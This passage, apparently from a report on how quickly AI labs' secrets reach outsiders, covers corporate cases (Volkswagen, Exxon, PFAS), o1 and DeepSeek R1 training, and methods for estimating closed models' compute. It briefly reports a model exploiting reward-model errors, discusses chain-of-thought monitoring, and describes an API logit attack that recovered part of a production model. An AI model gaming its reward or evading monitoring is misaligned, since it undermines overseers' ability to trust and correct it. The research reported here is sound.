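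Showing intent required internal records and witnesses. In its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American standards and sold well, and had told engineers to develop the software. It also admitted that employees had lied to regulators after the West Virginia study and had destroyed documents.

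Outsiders later reconstructed the software itself. In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) analysed code from engine computers and identified the conditions it used to recognise a test. They then wrote a program to search about 900 versions of the code for similar features and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. In principle they could have done this before 2014, but few people had a reason to look for a test detector in engine software until somebody had measured the exhaust.

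### Exxon's forecasts and everyone else's

In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists at the oil company Exxon studied how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the climate. Journalists at InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published accounts of this work in 2015, based largely on internal documents and company archives.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all the known warming forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They compared the forecasts with later temperatures and found that 63% to 83% were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same rate as independent academic and government models from the same period.

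In this case the underlying science was public. In 1979 a panel convened by the US National Academy of Sciences publicly estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and Exxon's scientists published some of their own work in journals. Public knowledge of the climate was therefore close to current with Exxon's, but most people did not learn for more than thirty years that the company's own scientists had reached the same conclusions.

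ExxonMobil says its critics misrepresent its history, and cites its scientists' publications as evidence that it hid nothing. The publications do show that the research was not a trade secret. But outsiders could not tell from them what scientists had told managers, and in 2000 the company's chief executive was still saying that climate science was too uncertain for reasonable predictions. Supran and colleagues could study only documents that had survived and become public. Because some of the forecasts in those documents came from outside scientists, the documents are better evidence of what the company had been told than of any special forecasting ability.

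Governments had enough independent science to negotiate a climate treaty in 1992 without seeing Exxon's files. The internal documents matter more in court. When Massachusetts sued Exxon in 2019 for misleading consumers and investors, the state had to argue about what the company knew when it made its public statements, and accurate forecasts by academics could not establish that.

### What chemical companies knew about PFAS

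PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used in non-stick pans, stain repellents and firefighting foam. The company 3M made one of them, PFOA, and sold it to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon.

*The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006 with the public scientific literature. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology reported that Teflon materials could enlarge rats' livers at low doses and advised workers to avoid skin contact. By 1970 the company had information that one such substance was highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 a DuPont laboratory found that dogs given a single dose of PFOA died within two days. Around 1980 DuPont and 3M learned that two of eight pregnant employees who had worked with the chemical had babies with birth defects. Eight pregnancies were too few to establish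 a cause but gave reason to investigate, and the companies did not tell the public.

Gaber and colleagues say that the industry knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community. They also say that scientists had publicly established it by the late 1990s, which would make the lag less than thirty years. The length of the lag depends on whether it ends with the first convincing public studies or with broad recognition by health experts. Either way, it is many times longer than the lags in the surveys of rivals.

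Outsiders came close to part of the secret much earlier. In 1968 Donald Taves, a researcher at the University of Rochester, reported an unfamiliar form of fluorine in human blood. By 1976 he and two colleagues had found that it resembled PFOA and suggested commercial products as a source. Documents from Minnesota's lawsuit against 3M record that one of the researchers, Warren Guy, telephoned the company in 1975 to ask about possible sources, and that its staff pleaded ignorance. Without the company's help, the researchers could detect something in the blood but could not easily learn where it came from or what it did. Only the manufacturers had the results of their animal tests and the medical records of the most exposed workers.

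The secret came out after a farmer near DuPont's plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia, sued the company in 1999 over the deaths of his cattle. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal files and in 2001 sent many of them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The files allowed the agency to accuse DuPont of breaking a law that required it to report evidence of substantial risk, an accusation that independent toxicology alone could not have supported. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million. Where AI companies have a duty to report risks, regulators gain a similar advantage if they can find out when a company has failed to report.

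The internal documents did not show how dangerous the chemical was to people at ordinary exposures. A separate settlement with residents paid for a study of about 69,000 people whose water contained PFOA. By 2012 an independent panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. Regulators could use these findings to judge what level of contamination was acceptable, but the study might never have happened without a court case that exposed the problem and made DuPont pay.

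### Why the public waits longer

Rivals usually have better access to a company's secrets than the public does. They can hire the people who did the work, talk to the company's engineers and buy from the same suppliers. Public researchers often have only the product, and how much this matters depends on the secret. Volkswagen's emissions could be exposed this way because anyone with a car and the right instruments could measure them, but researchers could not learn what had happened to DuPont's employees by studying its products.

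Rivals can also afford to spend more, because a company that pays 65% of an innovator's costs to copy a product hopes to earn the money back from sales. A university that discovers a hidden danger can publish the finding, but it has no sales to cover its costs and may be sued. The West Virginia tests were cheap, but a toxicology programme can cost many times as much, and a researcher may not know in advance which of thousands of chemicals is worth testing.

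The surveys of rivals also measure something easier than public discovery. Mansfield measured how long competitors took to get the information, even if they then told nobody. The public learns it only if someone publishes it, and a competitor often gains more by using it privately.

Competitors may have even less reason to publicise a danger, because their own products may share it. 3M and DuPont both had evidence that PFOA was harmful while they were making money from it. An AI lab that works out a rival's training method can use it in its next model, but publicising a safety failure in the rival's models may draw attention to failures in its own. One company's disclosure can still help expose problems at another, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic in July 2026, but only Anthropic could search its own records.

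## Reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasoned at length before it answered, and kept most of its training method private. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, and published its training method. Outsiders still don't know how closely that method resembles OpenAI's.

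### Training a model to reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each, but a hard problem may need far more. If the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, it can use each step to work out the next, and it may correct a mistake before giving an answer. By 2022 researchers had found that telling a model to think step by step improved its answers.

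A model that has only learned from human text tends to imitate the solutions people write down, which usually leave out the false starts and the checking. Reinforcement learning avoids this. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. This method doesn't need human-written solutions, but it does need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

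### What OpenAI revealed and withheld

OpenAI had an early version of the work behind o1, called Q*, by November 2023, ten months before it released the model. Journalists had learned the name by then, but not how Q* worked. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, gives Q* as an example of a long-kept secret in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which he wrote with a colleague.

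OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the main idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break down difficult steps and try another approach when one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily both with more training and with more time to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

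OpenAI did not say what it had rewarded, which problems it had used or how large the model was. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but users of the product saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI gave safety as one reason for hiding the full chains. It wanted to monitor them for signs of manipulation, which meant letting the model express its thoughts freely, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison called it frustrating that customers still paid for the hidden tokens.

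### What outsiders guessed

Many outsiders suspected that o1 used some form of tree search, in which a model proposes several possible next steps, a second model estimates how promising each one is, and the program explores the best of them further. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players by combining tree search with reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduced o1 as merging language models with "AlphaGo-style" learning. Brown was also known for poker programs that relied on search.

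Another popular guess was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Some public evidence also supported this guess. OpenAI researchers had published a study of step-by-step rewards in 2023, and OpenAI lists the study's lead author, Hunter Lightman, among o1's foundational contributors. The o1 announcement also mentioned a "learned scoring function" that raised the AIME score to 93% by choosing among 1,000 attempts, although that function ranked whole attempts rather than individual steps.

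Replication projects in late 2024 used both ideas. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built trees of possible solution steps, used a reward model to judge the steps, and trained a model on paths that included mistakes and their corrections. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released that November, used Monte Carlo tree search, the search method also used in AlphaGo.

In a talk that autumn, the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter set out four hypotheses about how o1 worked. OpenAI might have used search, rewarded individual reasoning steps, trained the model to correct itself, or simply generated many attempts, checked the final answers and trained on the successful ones. The last was closest to what DeepSeek did. Outsiders had thought of roughly the right method, but they couldn't tell from OpenAI's announcement which of the four would work.

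### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek showed a preview of its model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, the first public version of o1. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, DeepSeek's preview performed comparably to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks and displayed its reasoning. The full model followed on January 20, 2025, with the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

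DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In the first experiment, which produced R1-Zero, the researchers gave the model questions with checkable answers. Programs compared its final answers to math problems with the known ones and ran its code against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but neither depended on how it reasoned.

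For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the others in its group and calculates an "advantage":

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question whose correct answer is 12 and, for simplicity, the reward depends only on correctness.

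| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.25) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first answer, including its reasoning, and less likely to write the other three. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, because success on an easy question is weaker evidence of good reasoning. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from comparing them. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

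The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is especially difficult for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a predicted one. It also limits how much a single update changes the model, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

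R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer, and words associated with checking, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. The researchers had not asked for either change, but longer and more careful reasoning more often led to a correct answer.

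R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then collected good answers from the resulting model, trained on them along with examples of writing and other general tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments.

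| Test | GPT-4o | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 9.3% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 759 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.9% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 38.2% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 figures are OpenAI's own. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but did far worse on factual recall, which depends more on the base model than on training in reasoning. R1's training data could have included versions of older test questions from the web, so DeepSeek also tested it on the 2025 AIME, held after R1 was trained. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1.

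### The methods that failed

Guo and colleagues also tried both popular guesses. They had trouble with a process reward model from the start, because it is hard to define one step in general reasoning and harder still to judge whether a step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model's errors, so the researchers would have had to keep retraining the reward model.

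Monte Carlo tree search had different problems. A Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves, but a language model can continue a text in far more ways. When the researchers limited how far the search could branch, it tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and they could not train one good enough to keep improving the system.

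DeepSeek's researchers caution that their failures do not prove that these methods can't work. OpenAI may have had better data, more compute or a skill that DeepSeek lacked. But the results suggest that the replication projects may have struggled to match o1 partly because they were attempting something harder than necessary.

Outsiders may also have been misled because their models were too small. When the DeepSeek team first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. It worked once they moved to models with 32 billion or more. A university group with a small model could have tried the right method, seen it fail and gone back to tree search. The paper's results are not entirely consistent, because reinforcement learning did later raise the AIME score of a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised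 in mathematics. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The starting model's skill may therefore matter as much as its size.

### The same method or an equivalent one?

R1 closely resembles o1. Both companies used reinforcement learning on chains of thought, both models learned to backtrack and correct themselves, and both improved with more training and more thinking time. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1, but different training can produce similar behaviour, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to compare how the two models were trained.

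The best evidence comes from Mark Chen, whom OpenAI lists among the leaders of the o1 research. Shortly after R1's release, he publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found "some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found while developing o1. Chen knew both methods, since DeepSeek had published its own, and he had little commercial reason to flatter a competitor. He did not say which ideas the two shared, so the methods may differ in other ways. OpenAI might also have used step-by-step rewards at some stage, or discovered tricks that made training cheaper or more reliable.

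Researchers could therefore read DeepSeek's paper and try its method for training a reasoning model, but their only information about how OpenAI had trained o1 was still a short announcement and a compliment. Safety researchers have reason to care about OpenAI's method. Shlegeris would like to know more about how companies train their reasoning models, because training that shapes a model's final answers may also put pressure on its chain of thought and so make the chain less useful for monitoring.

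### What the release of o1 gave away

By September 2024, DeepSeek and OpenAI's other rivals knew that a model could reason as well as o1. OpenAI had also named the two main ingredients and published charts showing that performance improved with more compute for each. DeepSeek therefore learned much more about how to build such a model than Soviet physicists learned about how to build a bomb from the news of Hiroshima.

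DeepSeek was already working in the right direction before o1, and had published GRPO in an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. It might have reached something like R1 without o1, but nobody can say when.

What happened at other companies is some evidence that the announcement mattered. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about reinforcement learning with chains of thought. If that is right, well-funded labs full of experts missed the idea, or at least its importance, during the ten months that OpenAI kept it secret. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* notes that DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all followed shortly after the launch. But Shlegeris's account is second-hand, and some of these companies may already have been close to releasing their own models.

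DeepSeek published its method four months after the launch of o1, but at least 14 months after OpenAI had its early version. The four-month lag indicates how long a company's lead may last once a product is on sale, but the longer lag is more useful to outsiders who want to know what labs are working on.

### Distillation

A company can also copy an ability without working out how to produce it. In distillation, developers train one model on another model's outputs. Guo and colleagues used R1 to help produce 800,000 examples, then trained smaller open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a base model of the same size that they trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. Developers with access to R1's answers could have made the better model without knowing anything about rewards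 or advantages.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing the same to its models. It told the Financial Times that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but did not go into detail, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders had not seen the evidence, so they could not assess it.

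DeepSeek partly concedes the point in its paper. It says that it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers deliberately. The base model may therefore have learned some of what it knows from OpenAI indirectly.

DeepSeek could copy little of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid the chains of thought from users and showed only summaries and final answers. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also used rewards for correct results rather than examples of reasoning. In the experiment with Alibaba's mathematics model, reinforcement learning considerably improved a model that could not have learned from o1's outputs, since Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports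 that outside experts found DeepSeek's denial credible, partly because other labs' replications suggest that the method works without OpenAI's outputs.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek had come up with new ideas and built them on other people's work. That seems fair. DeepSeek probably got some help from OpenAI's text in its base model's training data and certainly got help from OpenAI's announcement, but it had to figure out for itself how to make the reinforcement learning work.

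R1 also changed how OpenAI talked about secrecy. Within two weeks of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive said the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). Keeping a method secret gives a company less of an advantage once a competitor has published one that works about as well.

### The Chinchilla rule

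Labs may also have known early how best to divide their computing power. Training compute depends mainly on a model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it learns from, so a lab with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large and use only about 1.8 times as much text.

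In March 2022 DeepMind published a correction that recommended increasing model size and training data equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same training compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Many of the largest models of the time had been much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

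Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it, and that it would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. This is plausible because several of the researchers behind the 2020 rule had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and both companies were training models of many sizes, which could have revealed the mistake. But he names no document, person or date, so we can't tell from his account how long the companies had known. GCHQ's claim to have invented public-key cryptography was much easier to check, because there were dated papers and records at another agency.

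Outsiders could not easily have checked it from the products either, because the rule shows up in a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and labs increasingly kept both private. Even full disclosure about GPT-4 would not settle the matter, because if the model followed the rule, OpenAI could have learned it from DeepMind's paper. The paper appeared before OpenAI finished the main part of GPT-4's training, which Shlegeris estimates was about seven months before the March 2023 release.

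If Shlegeris is right, three companies had the same important result but only one published it. An outsider going by publications would have credited DeepMind alone and assumed the other two learned it in 2022.

### How far open-weight models trail

R1 is a single case, and possibly an unusually fast one. Epoch AI has measured more generally how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three in its earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

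The "significantly better" test favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up when its score is slightly lower but within the margin of error. If the open-weight model must score higher, the gap grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

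Epoch AI warns that even this may be too favourable. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, and these models do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared when open and closed models first reached the same scores on 17 benchmarks. The gap was about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. It was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Some of the private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of them and outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

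These figures measure how long it takes to match a product, so they are a poor guide to how much outsiders know. Companies probably trained open-weight models partly by distillation, so, as Shlegeris points out, the developers may be further behind in their methods than their models are in ability. Both analyses also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. On that basis, the gap between o1-preview and R1 is 4.3 months, which excludes OpenAI's ten months of private work. A lab that stopped releasing its best models would appear to be losing its lead.

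## Estimating the size and training compute of closed models

DeepSeek published almost everything an outsider needs to calculate the training compute of R1 and the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind seldom publish this information for their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate. DeepSeek disclosed the inputs to both standard formulas for training compute, so anyone can compare the results.

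### Two ways to count operations

One formula counts the arithmetic. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". The estimate of its training compute should therefore include only the roughly 37 billion parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate about 18 times too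 high.

The other formula uses the hardware:

*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that chips reach, is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, the chips would have done 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The two formulas agree if utilisation was 33%.

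This is only a partial test, since the 33% comes from assuming that the formulas agree. But a result of 5% or 90% would have made at least one of DeepSeek's numbers look wrong. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 30% to 50% would have estimated 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close enough for most purposes. Choosing the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast. Someone who assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have estimated 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.4 times too high.

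Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that doesn't require a guess about utilisation. It also labels each estimate by its precision. With 90% confidence, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a speculative one, because the evidence is second-hand reporting about the chips and the length of the training run. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from less than 10²⁴ to more than 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

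### Working back from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training hardware, the model's benchmark scores can still give a rough idea of its training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI collected the scores of models whose training compute it knew and fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then used each curve to convert a closed model's score into a compute estimate, and took the median across benchmarks. This gave an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

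To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them as if they were closed.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Across all its tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, probably because DeepSeek trained it unusually efficiently. A model that reaches a high score with little compute looks as if it had used more. The same would happen if a closed lab had secretly found a more efficient way to train, and outsiders couldn't correct for it. The models in the table are all open-weight, so the average error may be larger for closed models.

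Scores are also a poor guide to the training compute of reasoning models, which score higher partly because they think for longer before answering. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judged only that each had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also a threshold in European AI law. By mid-2025 it had counted 33 models above that level and another 22 that might be.

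### From electricity to chips

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a whole company has. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to help estimate how much electricity each site can use and when construction will finish. Researchers can then estimate how many chips that electricity could power.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its power use. OpenAI disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An Nvidia H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work, so 100 megawatts of GB200s would be equivalent to about 121,000 H100s.

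The answer therefore depends on which chips the company has. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

It also divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, by the going rental price. After adjusting for growth during the year, it got 1.64 million, 6% less than the estimate from electricity. For the end of 2024 the methods agreed less well, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from electricity. These comparisons test the conversions, but both methods start from figures that came from OpenAI or from reports about its finances.

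Anthropic had not disclosed its electricity use, so Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo from OpenAI to its investors. The memo said Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, around three-quarters as much as OpenAI. It is not an ideal source, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and was trying to impress investors. The gap in spending was also larger. Anthropic had reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. The two ratios may differ because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it.

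Data centres provided a separate check on Anthropic's chip total. Amazon had installed the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at a campus in Indiana that it reportedly built for Anthropic. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 more, but it was less clear that Anthropic was the only user, since satellite images can show a building's size but not who rents the chips inside. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so these sites were consistent with a total above a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total at 1.19 million, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

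### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI has made two conflicting estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. One is based on the hardware, which Epoch AI estimated partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that would be between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other estimate, apparently based on benchmark scores, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below that range.

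The hardware estimate is probably more accurate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Judging size by scores makes a model that performs badly for its size look smaller than it is, the opposite of what happened with DeepSeek-V2.

Outsiders who relied on the trend would have badly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. It gives no figure for GPT-5, so it provides only an upper bound, which depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

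Epoch AI's argument rests mostly on what made sense for OpenAI. Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, as on everything afterwards. The methods behind reasoning models changed this, because by Epoch AI's rough estimate they could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors close behind. The argument is persuasive, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured the result.

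Epoch AI's overview of its findings still describes the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The overview links to survey data from July 2026, but Epoch AI has no firm public estimate of a larger run from that year.

Outsiders can set rough limits on the training compute of later models by estimating a company's total computing capacity. If Anthropic used a tenth of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025 for one 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used a quarter, the run would have taken about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated on similar grounds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had used around 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate of total capacity is uncertain, and the share that went to a particular run is even more uncertain.

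### Measuring a model through its interface

In 2024 researchers found a way to measure part of a closed model directly. To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of this list is the model's width, and a wider model usually has more parameters.

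Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. Each token has two fixed weights. To score a token, the model multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the hidden layer and adds the results. If D's weights are 2 and −1 and the hidden layer contains 3 and 1, D's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The table shows the scores for three prompts.

| Prompt | Hidden layer (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
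|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can see that the third row is twice the first row minus the second. For token D, for example, 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. Any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two rows, because two hidden numbers determine all five scores. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the width. For a real model, the outsider collects thousands of rows and finds the point after which every new row is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding makes this point slightly less clear, but the outsider can usually still find it.

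OpenAI's interface showed the scores of only a few of the most likely tokens in each row, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Researchers could raise a few tokens at a time into the visible list, subtract the amount they had added to each score, and repeat until they had the whole row.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on OpenAI's small Ada and Babbage models. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final layer of each, apart from some unavoidable ambiguity in how to write it down, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed their figure but asked them not to publish it.

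Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. A standard model has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so one with that width and 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion. But the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B has the same width and number of layers, and its experts bring the total to about 47 billion. The width alone therefore left a large range of possible sizes for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it did not indicate how much text OpenAI had trained the model on.

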